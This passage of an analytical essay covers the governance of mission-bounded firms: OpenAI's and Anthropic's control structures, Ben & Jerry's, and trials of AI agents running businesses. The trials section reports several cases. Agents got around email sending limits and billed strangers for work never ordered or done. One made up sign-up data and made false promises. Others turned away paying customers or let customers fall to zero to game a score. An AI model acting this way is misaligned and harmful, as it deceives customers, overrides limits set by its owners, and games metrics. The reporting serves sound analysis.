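- It appoints all the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them.
- Its safety and security committee can require the company to hold back a model.
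- It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

The foundation had given up a claim that would pay out only if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful, and in return it received a share of any success. The table shows roughly what the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement, assuming the 2023 press reports were right and investors' capped claims came to about $255 billion, including Microsoft's original $13 billion.

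| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Almost nothing | $52 billion |
| $345 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | $745 billion | $260 billion |

The true break-even point would be higher than $345 billion, because the table leaves out employees, investors who arrived after 2023 and the reported annual increases in the caps. It also leaves out the extra shares the foundation may get after 15 years. But it should still be true that the more successful OpenAI becomes, the more the public's side lost by giving up the cap.

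Unlike xAI, OpenAI could not drop its limits on its own, because its origins as a charity gave two state governments a say in the decision. The process took most of a year. The attorneys general did not save the cap, but they probably deserve much of the credit for preserving the foundation's power over the board, which the December 2024 plan would have ended. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of 2025.

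### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this was not enough because the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it or give them any incentive to look after it.

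In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust like the one that holds Patagonia's voting shares. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The trust would also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

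Raising money usually gives investors more influence, but Anthropic's timetable reversed that effect. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, the trust would get its majority in May 2027 or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic seems to have passed $6 billion by the first half of 2024, so outside money brought the trust's majority forward by two years or more.

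Anthropic's trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but did not have one in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust chose directors for four of the seven seats, ordinary shareholders for two (held by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei), and holders of preferred stock for one. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. The trust's choices therefore filled three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

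### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its public offering, which closed on November 20, 2026. That comes to about $93.5 billion. Buyers received almost no power over the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed three days earlier, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
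|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including on the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | No |
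| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share follows the Class A holders' vote if most of the founders cannot agree. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

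Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Together the seven hold about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with around 2% of the profits and a majority of the general votes. As at Patagonia, the people in control would then gain less by abandoning the purpose, but bad decisions would also cost them less.

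A hostile bidder or an activist fund has almost no way to gain power in this company. Someone who bought every Class A share would still lose any general vote in which the founders voted together, and could not choose most of the directors. If Northport adopted this structure, the bidder with $120 million would have to persuade the founders and probably deal with the trust too. But like public benefit status, the structure would not keep Northport small.

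The trust's influence is also narrower than its majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but for the most part it could do so only by choosing directors who would block them.

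The trust also has a direct say in some decisions about dangerous capabilities. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that under the company's policy, the chief executive and another executive normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. Sharma adds that one of the trust's board seats now carries extra approval requirements.

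### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Most critics of such arrangements expect the people guarding the mission to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much for the mission. They define guardians as people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. As far as they can tell, only three companies have had such guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

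When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a mostly independent board would protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

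Supporters of Israel boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor got involved. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever fought each other in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors' decision led to this arrangement, although they had considered those sales incompatible with the company's mission. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

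Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble," because the guardians harmed investors and also defeated their own aim. They note that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute cannot account for all of that loss, because Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors learned that it had tried to buy GSK's consumer health business for £50 billion. The case could equally suggest that the guardians had too little power, since Unilever controlled operations and could therefore undo the board's decision. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper covers.

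OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's other example. In their account, the directors who dismissed Altman nearly destroyed the company, and many of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. They think the same danger remains, because the foundation still controls the board and investors cannot remove it. They acknowledge that two companies are a very small sample, and the law firm's review casts some doubt on whether Altman's dismissal was about the mission at all.

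Their explanation of the problem is more useful for Northport than their count of failures. Benefiting society is an open-ended aim, so guardians can interpret it almost as they like, and nobody can measure how well they pursue it or reward them for success. A bounded goal probably suits guardians better. Northport's goal is easy to check, so its trustees would have a much narrower job, and a trustee who wanted to use the company for some other cause would find little in the goal's terms to support it.

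### Who can overrule the trust

Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic has avoided this sort of trouble partly because investors could remove the trust's powers. When they wrote in May 2026, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They think it protects investors from reckless guardians but makes the guardians more likely to be too timid.

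In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was planning to give its founders extra votes for the first time, with the stated aim of insulating them from outside shareholders. By September, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

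Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the resulting filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the power that Fried and Reiter saw as investors' protection now belongs mainly to insiders, and a pension fund that bought shares in November cannot count on it. The trust would also now be better protected from outside investors than from the people who work at Anthropic. Under the early October charter, loops noted, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock also required the trust's consent, so any way to overrule the trustees had to be in the separate trust agreement.

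This makes the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's warning about employees more important. Anthropic's staff hold stock, so they could lose a lot of money if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model. They may also have a formal vote on the trust's future, which OpenAI's staff did not need to prevail in 2023. Employees who joined because they cared about safety might use that vote to defend the trust. The founders might defend it too, since they have pledged to give away most of their shares and so have less reason to care about the price. Nobody outside the company can know how either group would vote in a crisis.

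Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes, but they also supply it with servers, which the chapter identified as the source of Microsoft's leverage. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has already promised to buy, whoever controls the votes. A firm with a bounded goal could not safely sign such contracts, because paying for them would require it to grow past its target.

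It is also hard for outsiders to make the trustees do their job. Sharma reports that shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year to enforce the trust agreement, and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, that is at least tens of billions of dollars of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement. The chapter had already observed that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but were unlikely to sue trustees who allowed something profitable and dangerous. The filed agreement doesn't solve that problem unless the founders or the trustees themselves choose to act.

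### Predictions and events so far

OpenAI has removed its cap, and Anthropic has given its founders a majority of the general votes. Much of the rest of the debate is about things that have not happened. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter predicted that both companies would probably drift toward maximizing profit. The removal of the cap fits that prediction, but it is only limited evidence of foresight because OpenAI had announced its restructuring plan before the chapter appeared. The OpenAI Foundation can still replace the company's whole board. At Anthropic, the trust still chooses most of the directors. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, which is a reasonable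 worry about how the trustees will act but not evidence that Anthropic has drifted.

Fried and Reiter predicted that few companies will deliberately install guardians whom investors cannot remove. Anthropic's listing is some evidence against their reasoning, since investors paid $93.5 billion for shares that gave them little say over the trust. Those investors may have wanted the shares badly enough to accept any terms. They were also used to weak voting rights, since Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. An ordinary company with slower growth might have to sell such shares at a much lower price, and Northport has no growth to offer.

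Another of Fried and Reiter's predictions seems better supported. They expect guardians at one or two companies to do society little good, because competitors will take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company turns down. Mowshowitz finds much the same view in Anthropic's filing. On his reading, the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its own AI to speed up the development of better AI. A trust that chooses directors does not relieve that competitive pressure.

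The trust's known actions so far are mostly appointments. Sharma describes a situation that would test it, in which customers are waiting for a new model, the company has already reserved the computing capacity, and the safety team wants more time. The directors the trust chose would then have to decide whether Anthropic should miss its sales forecast.

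## What changes when an AI runs the firm

People still run OpenAI and Anthropic, but a few much smaller businesses now have AI systems setting prices, buying advertisements and answering customers. Their owners have mostly told these systems to make as much money as possible, which limits how much we can learn from them about Northport. They still give some idea of how an AI manager treats its instructions.

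### What owners tell AI managers to do today

Andon Labs tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses. In December 2026 it published the results of a trial in which AI systems thought up their own businesses and competed to make the most profit (*Make Me a Million-Bench*). According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), three models each started five real businesses, each with $1,000 and its own bank account. Under the rules, the models could not send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

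| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, for a total of $2,742 before computing costs. Astra came first because it hardly traded. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly. In Andon Labs' words, it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." An order to maximize profit does not lead a firm to grow when each sale costs more than it brings in.

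Bottleneck Labs had worse results in an August and September trial, reported in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." They earned nothing from customers. Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, offered to check software code for faults and emailed free reports to strangers. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it switched to invoices from the payment company Stripe, which would email them itself. It sent 50, totaling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered and it had not done. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales action. Another model, Grok 4.5, got around its email limit the same way and billed people for $81. Bottleneck stopped both runs and canceled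 every invoice.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which the company put the model in charge of a phone app with 61 users and gave it the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." A day later, the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

Simulations allow longer trials. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run an imaginary subscription-software company for 500 days. Each model started with $1 million and was scored on the cash it had at the end. Only three models finished above $1 million even in the best of their three attempts: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Those models are older than the ones in Andon Labs' trial.

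In their best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both let their customer numbers fall to zero long before the 500 days were up. That is sensible if the score counts only the closing cash balance and not whether a working business remains. Northport's mandate avoids this particular problem by requiring $10 million every year.

AI managers do better in simpler businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models on their bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with about $15,500 on average. Andon Labs also put an AI system in charge of a real vending machine at Anthropic's office. A year later, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted people could do much better. Like Northport, an office vending machine has steady customers from the first day, while the models in the December trial had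 77 hours to find theirs.

In July 2026, the San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, put an AI in charge, and double the business's revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes.

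By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and put a network of AI agents called Steve in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the first had more than doubled its monthly revenue, the second's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall's announcement said the second business had stabilized after five years of decline. Both descriptions can be true, and two or three months of figures from companies Skyfall chose would not prove much either way.

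Although a company can meet a target of doubling its revenue, Skyfall built Steve to keep improving a business's results, so the target is more like Unilever's 20% margin target than a bounded goal.

### Why these trials cannot test a bound

None of these trials compares a bounded mandate with a maximizing one, so none can show what a bound would prevent. Qwen had earned nothing when it began sending the Bottleneck invoices, so it would have had the same reason to send them if the prompt had been "earn $500, then stop." The instruction to make as much money as possible may still have been the cause. But the two kinds of goal differ only once a company reaches its target, and nearly all of these businesses were far from making a profit.

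Limits on activities look more useful at this stage. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages, which caused most of the trouble in Bottleneck's trial. The two trials used different models and tools, so this is not a controlled comparison either. Still, a ban on a method applies from the start, whereas a profit target does not restrain a company that is losing money.

The nearest thing to a bounded competitor is a simple program that Chen and colleagues wrote for comparison, with fixed prices and fixed spending rules. Its best version sold to a single group of customers throughout and finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the AI models. Chen and colleagues had tried 24 versions on the same simulated market and reported the best one, so the result may be less encouraging for Northport's founders than it looks. The program also had no goal, and would have kept following its rules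 at any level of profit.

A proper test would start with a business that already earns slightly more than its target. Researchers would run copies of it with the same model, telling half to earn the target and half to earn as much as possible, and compare what they did with the surplus. This could show whether the bounded managers stop gathering resources, as the safety case for bounded goals predicts, or build ever-larger reserves. Simulators for such an experiment already exist, and it would cost little to run. The best Claude Fable 5 run in CEO-Bench used $265 of computing.

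### From policing managers to regulating goals

Much of company law exists because managers may serve themselves at the shareholders' expense, for example by overpaying themselves or avoiding difficult work. In their 2020 article *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected AI to reduce these internal problems. If software eventually replaced human directors, they argued, the law's main concern would become the harm that a company's software might do to outsiders, and the debate would center on what goals companies may set. They thought software would replace directors first in subsidiaries with narrow tasks.

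On their account, company law would become less like a private arrangement between investors and managers and more like public regulation. That would change the argument about shareholder primacy. A human director told to maximize shareholder value has wide discretion over what that means on a given day, but someone who writes the same words into an AI system's mandate has to expect the system to act on them thousands of times a day.

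Their argument only partly fits Northport. Delaware still requires human directors, so Northport's principals can serve themselves through the mandate they write. A board that wanted an easy life could set the target at $8 million. The trials also suggest that someone will have to keep supervising the AI managers, at least for now, because Qwen's owners did not want it to bill strangers.

Regulation aimed at harm could still protect a bound better than most devices available to founders. Suppose a regulator charged Northport $60 million, the full cost to outsiders, before letting it expand. Expansion would then be worth $90 million, less than the $100 million the company is worth with its bound, so no profit-minded bidder would want to remove the bound. Charging Northport the $60 million afterward would reduce the expected value of expansion by only $4.5 million, because in 92.5% of cases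 the company would have nothing left to pay with.

Armour and Eidenmüller warned that competition between jurisdictions would make it harder for lawmakers to respond. Brandeis described the same difficulty with capital ceilings. A charge on expansion would have to apply wherever Northport does business, regardless of which state chartered it.

All of this assumes that somebody writes the goal down. Nikolov and co-authors have studied machines that infer the corporate objective from managers' decisions, but that approach would probably serve a bounded company badly. Suppose Northport earned between $7 million and $9 million in each of the past five years. Its managers would have pursued every available parcel in the region, exactly as maximizing managers would, so a system that learned from their decisions would have no example of anyone stopping. The system might also treat the managers'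 habits as the owners' wishes. If the managers had been slow to raise prices because they disliked complaints, it could learn that low prices were part of the goal. The founders would need to state the bound explicitly.

The next four points are inferences that apply the law and the takeover and financing arithmetic to a company run by an AI. There are no court cases or takeovers involving AI-run firms with bounded goals to check them against.

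### A written goal is evidence

In *eBay v. Newmark*, craigslist's controlling shareholders damaged their own case by telling the court that they did not aim to maximize profit. Many human managers with similar views never write them down. An AI manager needs instructions, so Northport's bound is written down before any dispute begins, and a shareholder's lawyer could quote it.

The system's records might be more awkward than the mandate. Skyfall AI describes a "policy engine" that checks each of Steve's proposed actions against rules the owner has set. The engine allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, requires approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval above that. The rule stays on record with the decision, and a proposal can include a forecast with a confidence level. If Northport used something similar, a customer's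 request for deliveries in the next county could leave a permanent record of the expected profit and the rule that blocked the deliveries, whereas a human manager might simply not have returned the call and left no record.

One of the directors' best defenses was that nobody could prove the 7.5% chance of success. That argument is harder to make if their own system has been reporting 7.5% every month. They would still have some defense, because the business judgment rule still applies and the records would at least show that they were informed. They could also point out that no model in CEO-Bench beat a simple program with fixed rules, which is a fair reason to be careful with an AI system's business plans.

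Delaware's 2025 limits on inspection might keep shareholders from seeing much of this before they sue. A board-approved mandate would probably count as a formal document they could request, but the daily logs probably would not. Shareholders could ask for both once a case got past the early stages.

The same openness helps anyone who wants to keep the bound. If Northport's charter confined it to one region, a shareholder could prove a breach from the instructions and the logs, without working out what a manager had been thinking. So a written goal mostly hurts directors whose charter does not support it. Northport's board should either put the purpose in the charter or, if it really believes that staying small makes the shares most valuable, record its reasons alongside the mandate.

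### Less slack in the pursuit of profit

Few human managers work constantly to maximize profit. The disputed "quiet life" study suggested that they ease off further when the threat of a takeover weakens. This slack wastes shareholders' money, but it also makes the pursuit of maximum profit less harsh for everyone else.

Suppose a version of Northport has no bound and a payroll of $70 million. If its human managers pay drivers 5% more than they have to, because they know them and dislike arguments, the drivers get an extra $3.5 million a year. An AI manager told to maximize profit has no such reason to overpay them. It could look for savings on every route and shift without a takeover bid to force it.

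A bound therefore matters more in an AI-run firm than in one run by people. With human managers, a bounded company and a maximizing company may behave much alike, because people ease off even when their job is to maximize. If an AI manager does not ease off, how hard the company presses its drivers and customers depends on its mandate. But the bound protects drivers only in years when the company is on course to reach its target. If Northport were heading for $8 million in profit, a system with a $10 million target would have the same reason as a maximizer to cut drivers' pay by $2 million.

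AI managers have not been tireless in trials so far. Almost every agent in the Bottleneck trial spent most of its 72 hours in a sleep setting, and one stayed in it for more than 40 hours in a row. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at the start of its best CEO-Bench run, then became more passive after it had built up some cash. A human manager who slacks off gets an easier day, but the agents gained nothing from being inactive, so their inactivity is more likely a fault that developers are trying to fix. Founders should not count on AI managers still behaving this way in five years.

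Scruples also limit how far a manager will go in pursuing a maximizing goal, and the models differed in theirs. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up and also promised customers things it did not yet have. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. In an AI-run firm, some of the restraint that once came from the manager's character now depends on how a developer trained the model. That developer is not one of Northport's principals, and an owner who found one model too scrupulous could rent another.

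### A new owner can change the mandate at once

A bidder who buys a company run by people also gets its managers and their habits. Some of them will have joined because they liked the old goal. The new owner has to persuade or replace them, and many of the best may leave before it decides which. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power employees have when they threaten to leave together. Northport's AI systems cannot resign in protest, so a new owner could replace the instruction "do not expand" on its first day in control.

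Some buyers already plan their purchases around replacing the management. Skyfall looked for software companies with a few staff or contractors, and Stanciuc notes a report that any workers would get a "generous departure package." The founder of Rocketable, another start-up, wrote on Y Combinator's website that he buys existing software products because they come with customers and revenue, which lets him concentrate on automating the work. Both companies replace people with AI, which is slow and expensive, and the next buyer of a business they have automated could skip that step.

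The earlier takeover calculations assumed that a bidder could remove Northport's bound immediately and at no cost, which gave a gain of $50 million. Comparing Northport with a twin that has the same bound and prospects but is run by people shows what an AI manager changes. Suppose replacing the twin's managers and turning the company around would take two years and cost $10 million, and the twin would keep earning $10 million a year in the meantime. At a 10% annual discount rate, those earnings are worth $17.4 million today, and a company worth $150 million in two years' time is worth $124 million today. After subtracting the $10 million cost, the twin is worth $131.3 million to a bidder. For Northport, suppose the change takes a month and costs $1 million.

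| | Run by people | Run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the bidder | $131.3 million | $148.6 million |
| Bidder's gain at a price of $120 million | $11.3 million | $28.6 million |
| Chance of success at which the bidder breaks even | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Weight on harm at which shareholders would refuse every profitable bid | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The bidder's gain is about two and a half times as large when an AI runs the company. The last row uses Hart and Zingales's threshold for a vote on the sale, which is the extra value divided by the harm. For the human-run twin, the extra value is $31.3 million and the harm, which begins two years later than at Northport, has a present value of $49.6 million, so the threshold is about 0.63. Fairly public-spirited shareholders could therefore keep the twin's bound by voting against the sale, while Northport's shareholders would have to care almost as much about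 strangers as about themselves to do the same.

The two years, the month and the costs are all invented, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. However quickly a bidder can rewrite the mandate, the gain cannot exceed the original $50 million, because the firm cannot build depots or hire drivers any faster under new instructions. A quick change also doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because shareholders who understood the plan would hold out for $148.6 a share instead of $131.3.

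The ceiling disappears if the new owner can also change the mandate back, because the $150 million figure assumes a single all-or-nothing bet. Suppose the owner could spend $5 million on a trial in a neighboring town and learn for certain whether expansion would work. It would expand in the 7.5% of cases where expansion would work, and otherwise restore the old mandate and keep a company worth $100 million. Northport would then be worth 0.075 × $2 billion + 0.925 × $100 million − $5 million = $237.5 million.

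No real trial is that informative, and people can run trials too. But a company run by people loses staff and suffers confusion each time it changes direction, while an AI-run firm might face very little disruption. Northport's directors would have the same opportunity as the bidder. If they could run a reversible trial with little loss, they could no longer defend the bound by citing the risk of losing everything.

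Founders could try to restore the delay with a contract that makes the software supplier wait a year before accepting a new mandate, or with a notice period in the charter, but neither would deter a serious bidder. Waiting one year for a $50 million gain reduces its present value by only about $4.5 million, and a new owner could change suppliers or vote the notice period away. Effective protections keep the votes out of a bidder's hands, as a founders' majority or a purpose trust does, and an AI-run firm needs them more than its human-run twin does.

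### Fewer staff to pay and more computing to buy

A company that needs less outside money has less reason to accept an investor's terms, and AI managers could reduce how much a company with bounded goals needs to raise. Suppose a delivery company of Northport's size spends $10 million a year on managers, planners and office staff, and AI systems could do their work for $4 million. The company would save $6 million a year, enough to buy $15 million of new vans in two and a half years without selling any shares. It would also have fewer people to pay in stock.

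How much of the saving Northport could keep is uncertain. Its rivals can rent the same models, and if they pass their savings on to customers, Northport will have to lower its prices too.

A firm run by AI agents has to pay for their computing. PitchBook (2026), which researches private investment, expects companies to shift spending from salaried staff to AI agents, and treats the models, databases and security that the agents run on as their cost of goods sold. In the Bottleneck trial, seven agents spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on transactions, although they had started with only $2,100 between them. The computing came to $400 per agent over three days, a rate of nearly $49,000 a year, which is as much as some full-time employees earn. Andon Labs left computing out of its published results, so its 15 businesses lost more than it reported.

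CEO-Bench gives a more favorable picture: the best runs of its three most successful models cost between $153 and $348 for 500 simulated days. But a simulated day passes much faster than a real one, and simulated customers don't phone the company. A real delivery company's costs would depend on how often its systems had to replan routes and handle complaints.

The risk of a sudden price rise may matter more to Northport than the current size of its computing bill. A company with 100 office workers would rarely see its whole wage bill double in a year, but an AI-run firm that depends on a single supplier could see the price of its management double at the next contract renewal. If Northport's $4 million computing bill became $8 million, its profit would fall from $10 million to $6 million. It would miss its target, and it might have to raise money when it had little to offer an investor except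 permission to expand.

Building AI managers takes far more capital than renting them. Skyfall AI has money from Fidelity and several venture capital funds, which will presumably want the growth such funds usually need. Northport can leave building AI managers to others. It should rent its systems from a supplier that has no stake in Northport's growth, fix the price for several years if it can, and keep its records in a form another supplier could use.
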